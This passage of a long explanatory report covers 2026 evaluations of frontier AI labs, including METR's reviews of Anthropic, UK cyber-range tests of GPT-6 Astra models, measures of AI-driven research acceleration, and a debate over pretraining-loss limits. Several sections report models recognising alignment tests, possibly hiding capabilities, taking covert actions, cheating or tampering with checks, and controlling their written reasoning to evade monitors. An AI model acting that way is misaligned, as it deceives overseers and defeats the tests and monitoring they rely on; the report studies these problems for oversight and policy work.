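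The companies also control how long the access lasts. Apollo's and Transluce's assessments end after a few weeks or months, and any further work needs OpenAI's agreement. Anthropic describes METR's access as ongoing, but it remains voluntary. By signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, both companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes, but they still choose which ones.

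Even a permanent team might be too small. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". METR had already been short of people when it helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

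### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October, METR reviewed the claim in Anthropic's August risk report that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. METR accepted this conclusion but distrusted much of the argument for it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR did not yet have employee-like access and relied solely on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

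Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that the faults Anthropic knows about would do little damage, and that its tests are very unlikely to have missed a severe and general fault. If some of this is wrong, the report argues, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

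METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

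This verdict is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it raises a concern about the method. If the risk is low because the models' ability is limited, the reassurance weakens with each more capable model, even if nothing else changes. Anthropic would then have to rely on its alignment tests and monitoring, the parts of the argument that METR trusted least. A rule that accepted low risk as permission to continue would therefore need to take account of why the risk was low. If the reason was limited ability, the permission should lapse when a more capable model arrives.

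The rule would also have to distinguish risk from capability. In its November review, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, even though the models might have crossed the threshold for automated research. A limit tied to that threshold might have taken effect, while one tied to the risk estimate would not have.

### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

A high result can be much easier to interpret. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI systems practise attacks. This one imitated a company's network, and the institute had hardened it against attack and not planted any way in.

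Both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat the institute's small, weakly defended network.

The test favoured the models in three ways: the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Switching off the safeguards is reasonable in a test of ability, because a thief who stole the model could do the same. Because there were no defenders, the result does not show how the models would fare against a company whose security staff were watching. The setup error is the hardest of the three for a rule to handle, since a developer facing a limit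 could argue that its model had not passed the intended test. The institute could fix the error and repeat the test cheaply, but the rule would have to state whether the limit applied in the meantime.

The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards that apply both during development and after release. The same requirement applies at the Critical level for AI self-improvement.

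No halt is publicly known. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Zvi, *AI #195*, 2026). This is not necessarily a breach, because OpenAI may already have specified the safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are adequate. The case had a measurement, a trigger and independent support for the result, yet it produced no visible limit on development, and better testing would not have changed that.

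### How a low result can mislead

The Astra models demonstrated an ability by using it. When a model does not show an ability in a test, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the test misses the ability. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and their test misses half of the models that have it. If the model does not show the ability in the test, the chance that it has it falls only to about 5 per cent. If the test missed one dangerous model in ten, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent. A rule should therefore require evaluators to estimate how often their test misses the ability, for instance by trying it on models known to have the ability.

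More effort reduces this kind of error, but it may not help if a model underperforms on purpose. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Such capabilities would undermine the reason METR gave for agreeing that risk was low. If a model hid what it could do, the evidence of its limited ability and the evidence of its good behaviour would both be unreliable.

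A model may also behave well because it suspects a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Evaluators therefore learned little about how the model acts when it does not consider that possibility. The result does not show that the model was certain it was being tested, or that it would have behaved worse if it had suspected nothing.

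A model's good behaviour in a test could be much weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. If a model behaves well in all 300 trials of a test, and the trials resemble real use, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about 1 per cent of the time. But if it suspects a test in 96 per cent of the trials, and always behaves well when it does, only 12 trials show how it behaves without that suspicion. Evaluators can then be 95 per cent confident only that it misbehaves less than about 22 per cent of the time when it suspects nothing. This is the worst case, but evaluators could not rule it out from the score alone.

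Developers have known about this problem for some time. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a training method, tested with Apollo Research, that reduced covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task) by its o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the result, so some of the improvement may occur only when the model recognises a test.

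Embedded evaluators can partly get around this by studying records of ordinary work, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, needs this kind of evidence. But ordinary work seldom gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so a clean record shows little about how it would behave if it had one. Evaluators need both test results and work records, and should treat disagreement between them as a warning.

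A low result from a demanding test can justify letting a company continue with the same model and existing safeguards for a limited time. It gives much weaker grounds for removing those safeguards or for trusting the model to build its successor without close supervision. The result also goes out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the hardest UK network were accurate evidence about that model but provided no assurance about the next one.

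## Autumn 2026: Measuring how much AI speeds up AI development

A rule against using a model to build its successor needs some measure of how much models contribute to that work. Figures for Anthropic alone vary widely. In 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's production code and led 26 per cent of its research and development. Staff said that AI made them 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things, so all four could be correct.

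### Four measures of AI's contribution

The share of code is the fraction of a company's software that AI wrote. The share of research led by AI is the fraction of research work in which AI did more than assist. Researcher speed-up compares how much people get done with and without AI. The speed-up of capability progress compares how fast the company's models are improving with how fast they improved in the past, or would have improved without AI. Only this last measure is directly relevant to how soon a more dangerous model will arrive.

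In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher spends 2 days choosing an idea, 5 days writing code and, after a 10-day training run, 3 days studying the results. Then a model starts writing all the code in half a day and halves the time needed to study the results. The researcher's own work falls from 10 days to 4, a speed-up of 2.5 times, but the whole experiment only falls from 20 days to 14, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Although the model writes all the code, the researcher still leads all the research. If the idea turns out to be useless, the faster experiment does not improve the company's models.

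A model that leads only one project in fifty could still greatly speed up progress if that project halves the cost of training.

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, though The Decoder noted that the real gain in productivity was unclear. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the gain using several standard economic models. All of them imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, assuming each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. Kwa calls this a personal opinion that some colleagues disagree with.

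In a simple model of this kind, the gain in research output depends heavily on the assumptions. If code accounts for half of output, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If code accounts for a third, the gain is the cube root of 8, which is 2. If the new code also takes twice as many lines to do the same work, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and the two gains fall to 2 and about 1.6.

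Companies have also surveyed their staff. Anthropic concluded in February 2026, mainly from a survey of 16 people, that its models could not yet automate its research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended a bigger sample, more detailed answer options and other evidence that would give earlier warning. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all the work itself.

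Anthropic later published a self-reported productivity gain of around 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to say precisely what it thought had sped up, and suggested that a third party conduct the surveys. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before the model was announced, gave a lower outside estimate: research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI had sped up by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

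Controlled experiments should settle such differences, but they have become hard to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 per cent slower in early 2025, and began a larger experiment that August. By February 2026 it considered the new data unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). The developers who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would understate the benefit.

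### Anthropic's figures from September 2026

Claude had some part in more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research and development and led an estimated 26 per cent, so people led most of the work that it took part in. The 26 per cent estimate depends on what counts as leading and on how the company weighs small tasks against large ones. If Claude led six one-day tasks and people led four ten-day tasks, Claude's share would be 60 per cent by number of tasks and 13 per cent by time.

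The 26 per cent figure is therefore most useful for following one company over time, as long as the company keeps the same definition. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. However, the last tasks that people give up may be the hardest to automate.

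Anthropic's figure of about 6 per cent for the share of research compute used for safety covers only one week. Compute is easier to count than leadership, but a large training run that week would have lowered the share. The figure measures how little of the computing power behind the faster research went into making the results safe, not how much the research sped up.

### METR's study of Anthropic

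METR tried to measure progress across all of Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in each kind of training, and the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning. METR also saw staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, forecasts for a future model, and records of who had contributed to which advances. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for information. METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

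The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For scale, scores on Epoch AI's public index rose by roughly 10.5 points a year between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1.9 times that rate would be about 20 points.

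Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 times Anthropic reported when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that the company had not released. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR dated each model from when most employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Including the unreleased models also made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump.

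The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from underestimating how capable those models were.

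Most of the METR team concluded, from the index and non-public evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The Associated Press reported some disagreement within the team. The conclusion is limited to well-specified tasks. Benchmarks mostly contain problems whose answers a computer or an expert can check, so they are a poor guide to how well a model chooses which problem to work on.

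METR listed reasons why its estimate might be too high or too low. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look higher than it was. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects grew.

### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it could check this against Anthropic's records for each kind of training. If training compute grows at the same rate in both periods, it helps to explain the progress in each but not why the second was faster. This finding does not by itself rule out a contribution from more compute for experiments, which use chips without producing a finished model.

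METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help.

AI progress can speed up without AI doing any of the research. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. When a company adopts a powerful new method, its models' scores will rise faster whether a person or a model thought of the method.

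The 12-times figure comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji on how much the most capable internal model had sped up their work. The average was about half that a few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a person who finishes a task 12 times faster may spend the time saved on work that was not worth doing before.

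AI mostly helped people with research and rarely did it alone. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human involvement. There were signs that AI's independent contributions would soon become more important.

METR had expected a marked acceleration to be hard to achieve, because each advance tends to take more effort than the last and progress has depended on growing compute. But it saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the individual bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

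The public cannot check much of this reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and the cuts included the detailed description of the data and the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so outsiders can see where the gaps are, but not whether the missing evidence supports a figure closer to 1.3 or to 3.

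### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

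This is an example of a high share of code without a measured acceleration in capability. The remaining 12 per cent of code changes cannot be compared with the 26 per cent of research that Claude led at Anthropic, because the first figure is a share of software changes and the second is a share of all research and development.

Google DeepMind's result conflicts with METR's less than it seems to. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use different indices and models, and one company may be further along. A small acceleration is also hard to detect. METR had a year of scores from Anthropic and still got an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a company whose progress had sped up by a fifth might honestly report no significant change.

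In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. The position may have changed within a few weeks, or both statements could be true of the same period. If improvements are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. A rule based only on acceleration would then miss a company that had come to depend heavily on its models.

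### AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR also tested how much AI agents could achieve alone, using a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. Competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) chose it because the work resembles pretraining research and years of human contributions show roughly how much effort each improvement took. By April 2026 the competition had credited four recent contributions to AI agents.

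The July experiment was meant to address a weakness of existing benchmarks. METR (2026) observed that few compare an agent with a person who has worked for more than 40 hours. Agents may also solve textbook problems but be unable to improve methods that experts have already refined. METR therefore started six models from a highly optimised record set in March and let each spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and other operating costs.

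Each model's result was an "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending beyond which further improvement costs more with the agent than with people. METR interviewed human contributors and estimated that each per cent of improvement from people costs roughly $2,500, a figure it considers very uncertain. Much of that money pays for ideas that fail. The six horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did reasonably well, according to The Decoder. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR checked them carefully.

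A separate experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect suggests why the gains were small. Its agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. Claude Opus repeatedly stopped working, while OpenAI's Codex kept working but could spend hours adjusting the same settings.

These results fit METR's findings at Anthropic, where people chose the direction and AI did much of the work. An agent that cannot find new ideas can still help a researcher test five times as many. The speedrun is also much smaller than a frontier training run, and the agents used models older than those behind Anthropic's recent acceleration. The experiment is therefore evidence against full automation in July, but little evidence against a doubling of the pace by October.

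### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, which dates from its 2024 policy, now requires capabilities to advance at twice the normal rate. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that the speed-up from AI was significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". As Brinsa describes, METR read a private version that was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used the private data to calculate a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

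When METR published its study in November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Later that month, according to Zinner, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of future models.

Judged on past progress alone, Cotra's claim is plausible but unproven. METR's estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2, with an interval that extends well to either side. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended period before AI contributed much to research, but METR's baseline was March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest earlier period was 20 per cent quicker than that baseline, the estimate falls to about 1.6.

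The policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, but the same evidence gives different figures depending on what "otherwise" means. If it means without AI's help, progress is only about 1.6 times as fast. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI, which is 0.72, so progress without AI would have run at 1.18 times the old rate. If "otherwise" means the old trend, the figure is 1.9 again.

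The subject matter also differs, since the policy concerns overall capabilities and METR is most confident about well-specified tasks. The condition about automation is easier to satisfy because it only has to be plausible that AI accounts for much of the doubling. An estimate of 80 per cent supports that even if the true share is considerably lower.

But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects. METR found no clear obstacle to further acceleration, and Anthropic has forecasts for models that nobody outside the company has seen. The measured rate is already near 2, so it is reasonable to expect it to pass 2. Cotra's claim therefore has better support under the policy's wording than it would under a rule that counted only observed progress. Anthropic's declaration is enough to decide the question under its own policy, but it doesn't show whether capabilities are in fact improving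 twice as fast.

### What a regulator would need

A regulator that used such a threshold would have to choose the index and the baseline before anyone knew the results. Otherwise, companies could argue for whichever earlier period made their recent progress look slow. The regulator would need the scores of every internal model, including unreleased ones, and the date on which staff began to use each one. It would also need the raw results to repeat the calculation under other assumptions. Some of the tasks should be secret, and all developers should be tested on the same set.

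The rule would then have to say what to do with an uncertain estimate. Suppose the trigger is 2 and the evidence is METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8:

| What the rule requires | Figure that decides | Does the limit apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator must show that acceleration is at least 2 | 1.5 | No |
| The best estimate must be at least 2 | 1.9 | No |
| The company must show that acceleration is below 2 | 2.8 | Yes |

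Putting the burden of proof on the company would give it a reason to supply better data, but could keep a limit in place for years because benchmarks are imprecise. Setting a lower threshold for closer inspection and a higher one for restrictions would make each estimate less decisive.

To separate AI's contribution from other causes, the regulator would need records of staff numbers and of compute for training and experiments. Even with those records, METR had to guess at the 80 per cent. A company could help by randomly assigning some research teams its newest model and others the previous one for several weeks, then comparing how many useful results each team produced. Researchers might accept an older model more readily than no AI at all. The comparison would miss benefits that spread between teams, but it would be far better evidence than a Slack poll.

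Such an experiment would also measure how much a single model contributed, which the index cannot do. The figure of 1.9 describes a company over a year in which its staff used several models. A rule that forbids using a particular model to build its successor needs evidence about that model. Restricting the new model would do little to slow development if teams using it did no better than teams using the old one, but if they did three times as well, it would be a mistake to wait for the company's yearly trend to change.

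Measurement is also slow. METR needed about a year of scores to estimate the new trend and 11 weeks to study Anthropic, which finished training at least one more model during the study. A regulator would need continuous access to the data. It would also need signals that change sooner than benchmark trends, such as the share of experiments that agents complete alone, or pretraining loss, which has fallen much faster at OpenAI since early 2026.

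It would also need to see what Anthropic removed from METR's public report, and the company could share that material in confidence. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena could produce the full November report, but a limit that depended on the rate of progress would also require the next set of figures before the company used its new model for research.

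## November and December 2026: The dispute over which measurement should set a limit

Benchmarks take months to reveal a change in the pace of progress, but a developer can read a model's pretraining loss during training. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, among other measurements. The limits would hold until monitoring reached a concrete milestone. On 4 December, Kaplan replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Both men want to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but they disagree about which measurement would give warning in time.

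### What pretraining loss measures

A language model reads a test text one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p_1 is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p_2 the probability it gave to the second, and so on, the cross-entropy loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so log-perplexity and loss are the same quantity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69. If it gave one correct token 90 per cent and the next 10 per cent, its average loss would be 1.20, because confident errors raise the loss sharply.

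Pachocki links particular values to the abilities that OpenAI saw in its models. The second column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave the correct token, assuming natural logarithms:

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability | Model | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning in writing |
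| About 0.76 | 47% | A model from 2026 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Future models | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Much of any computer program is easy to predict, so the seemingly modest gain from 37 to 47 per cent probably comes largely from the harder tokens, where it helps to understand what the program is doing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute remarked, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which loss. Loss is therefore a bad predictor of any particular danger, but Pachocki sees this uncertainty as a reason to have a limit. Testers can only look for abilities that someone has thought of, and he says OpenAI may not be testing today for whatever appears between 0.68 and 0.70. He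 also expects models in that range to recognise tests more often and today's alignment audits to work less well. Developers should therefore agree how to evaluate such models, and how to attack the safety cases for them, before anyone uses one.

He worries most about pretraining research. OpenAI's models went quite suddenly from being little help with open mathematical problems to solving one after another, and he thinks the same could happen there as soon as 2027. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

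Loss also has a clear advantage over compute, because a better pretraining method weakens a compute cap but lowers the loss, which brings the developer closer to a loss limit.

### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Pachocki admits that companies cannot yet compare their figures, because they train on different data, test on different texts and use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models read the same 3,000 bytes of code. The first model's tokenizer splits the code into 1,000 tokens, and the model's loss averages 0.80 per token. The second's splits it into 800 longer tokens, and the loss averages 0.95. The second model predicted the code better despite its higher average, because its total loss is 760 against the first model's 800. Dividing each total by 3,000 bytes and converting to bits gives 0.38 bits per byte for the first model and 0.37 for the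 second.

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested bits per byte for this reason. Microsoft had already made one direct comparison by testing its MAI-2 Base, with OpenAI's permission, on OpenAI's evaluation text. The model got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures were comparable because both companies used the same tokenizer. An industry-wide limit would need a text that no developer had trained on, so an independent evaluator would probably have to keep it secret.

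Another weakness is that loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki also concedes that loss does not measure progress made after pretraining, which became Kaplan's main objection.

Finally, nobody knows how low loss can go. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss if that minimum were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. As models approach the minimum, each further drop of 0.01 may bring a larger gain in ability, so developers could not safely space a series of limits evenly.

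### How fast loss is falling

OpenAI published figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to them, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the later rate, but in 2.7 years at the earlier one. Reaching 0.68 would take about six months at the later rate and 3.6 years at the earlier one. Companies that agreed on a limit in this range might therefore reach it in 2027 or around the end of the decade, depending on which rate continues.

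gw (2026), in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the bend. gw notes that it coincides with Spud, an OpenAI model from about March 2026, which OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Before Spud, gw says, OpenAI had failed for a long time to scale up pretraining. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the backlog of human research and then quickly made its training runs larger. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

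Pachocki's explanation is close to gw's. He attributes most of the steep fall to long-term investment in research and compute and a smaller part to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If a backlog caused the bend, the average since GPT-4 may be a better guide to the future. Loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76 in about three and a half years, or roughly 0.04 a year. At that rate it would reach 0.70 in about 17 months.

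Some of the bend may also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer produced longer tokens, it would have raised the loss per token and hidden some of the progress in 2024, making the early slope too shallow. That could not explain the drop during 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

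Even an accurate curve would not show that models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. A fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.75 does not necessarily bring the same gain in capability as a fall from 0.90 to 0.85.

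### Kaplan's example: GPT-4.5 and o3

Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve with his reply. Outsiders can compare only its slope with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. He then set OpenAI's loss figures beside the same models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
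|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.88, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but allowed o3, at 0.902, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rises by 22 points while the loss hardly changes. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

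The gap does not depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. Epoch AI's public index puts GPT-4o at 128.8, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts o3 at 146.8. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Pachocki could reply that GPT-4.5 had more potential than o3 and might have overtaken it with the same reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had not received that training, and customers found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A limit on loss stops a company from creating a model with that much potential, whatever the company planned to do with it.

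This is a reasonable defence of loss as one limit among several, but not as the only one, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from models with the same loss. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, although they were released almost three years apart. If companies had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could have made most of its progress up to late 2025 without breaking it. In February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* had already warned that planned laws relied on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other ways of improving their models.

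### Gaming a loss limit, and the risk of more reinforcement learning

Kaplan's second objection, as oaoage reports, is that a developer can change the measured loss by reorganising training or reformatting the test. A company facing a loss limit would want a bad score. It might leave most of the code out of pretraining, report a poor loss on code, and teach the model to program later. The finished model could be nearly as good as one pretrained in the usual way. An evaluator with access to the training records could catch this, but would need a definition of where pretraining ends.

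Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he warns that badly designed rewards can directly teach an agent to chase scores or pursue goals its developers did not intend. For example, if a programming task rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of checks, the model may learn to tamper with the checks. Lorica, citing Anthropic's post, adds that companies could use the time gained by a limit to look for better ways to train models.

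Anthropic's data somewhat support the idea that larger pretrained models behave no worse than smaller ones. On its automated misalignment score, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 got 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. Kaplan cautions that models' awareness of being tested complicates the comparison. In a November entry in METR's *Notes*, investigators compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looks fake or a task looks like a trap. A larger model may therefore score better partly because it recognizes alignment tests more often.

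Companies can apparently reduce the bad behaviour that reinforcement learning produces. The security startup Gray Swan tested how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios, and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Several other companies' models had rates above 10 per cent. But even at 0.8 per cent, an agent given 100 independent opportunities to cheat would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once. Kaplan's concern is therefore plausible, though nobody has shown that a loss limit would make models more dangerous overall.

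Kaplan concedes to Pachocki that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, where a monitor can't read it. He also notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked. These are reasons to watch pretraining closely. Kaplan still thinks developers could detect particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if they strengthened the monitoring models in step with the models they monitor.

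However, a model can become harder to monitor without any change in its loss. In an April experiment, METR gave four models a small amount of extra training in following instructions about their written reasoning. Their average rate of controlling that reasoning rose from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent on tasks unlike those in the training. If a limit is meant to keep models monitorable, evaluators need to measure monitorability directly.

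### How a capability index works, and how it fails

A capability index includes the effects of reinforcement learning because evaluators calculate it from the finished model's test scores. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

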